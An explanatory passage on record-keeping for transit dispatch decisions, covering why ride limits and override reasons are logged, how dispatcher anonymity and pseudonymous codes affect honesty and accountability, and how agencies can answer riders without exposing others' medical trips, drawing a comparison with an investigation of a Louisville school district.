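The dispatcher has to type only the reason, since the software can fill in everything else. The limits are easy to forget to record because they seem permanent. If the agency later raises its ride limit to 70 minutes, an investigator who sees only the new setting will not understand why the software rejected Van B.

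Few district staff in Louisville had kept notes of meetings or the reasons for decisions, so Prismatic often had to rely on people's memories. Several principals thought that emails from July and August 2023 were missing, but Prismatic could not prove that the emails had ever existed. One district leader felt encouraged to text instead of email, because staff thought public records law was less likely to apply to texts. Management denied encouraging anyone to get around the law and suggested that Prismatic had searched incorrectly.

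Transit agencies differ in how fully they can trace staff actions. In the Chicago pilots, each confirmation in the app shows that a supervisor reported giving an instruction, but not that the driver could safely follow it. DB InfraGO can trace less because dispatchers rate ADA-PMB's recommendations anonymously.

However, anonymity may make dispatchers more honest about a bad recommendation, or about their own mistake, because a manager cannot use the answer against them. Some people in Louisville feared that the district would retaliate if they gave Prismatic information. Horsley (2026), in *Kentucky auditor releases special examination of JCPS after GOP lawmakers requested it*, reports that state auditors also found a fear of retaliation in the district's culture. In a workplace like that, dispatchers who are required to give a reason will mostly enter vague ones, such as "operational need".

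An agency could replace dispatchers' names with codes and let only a reviewer outside their line of management match codes to names. The reviewer could then ask a dispatcher about a decision without telling the dispatcher's manager who made it. This works less well in a small control room, where anyone with the shift roster can guess who was on duty. There, the rules on using the records matter more than the codes. The agency could agree with staff that managers will not use the records to rank dispatchers or punish honest mistakes, and will open a named record only after a serious incident or a complaint. It should also set a date for deleting the names and let dispatchers see and correct their own records.

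Riders need answers from these records too, but a full record contains other people's addresses and medical trips. If the wheelchair user asks why a nearer van did not come, the agency can explain that another passenger already had that van's wheelchair position, without revealing who that was or where they were going.
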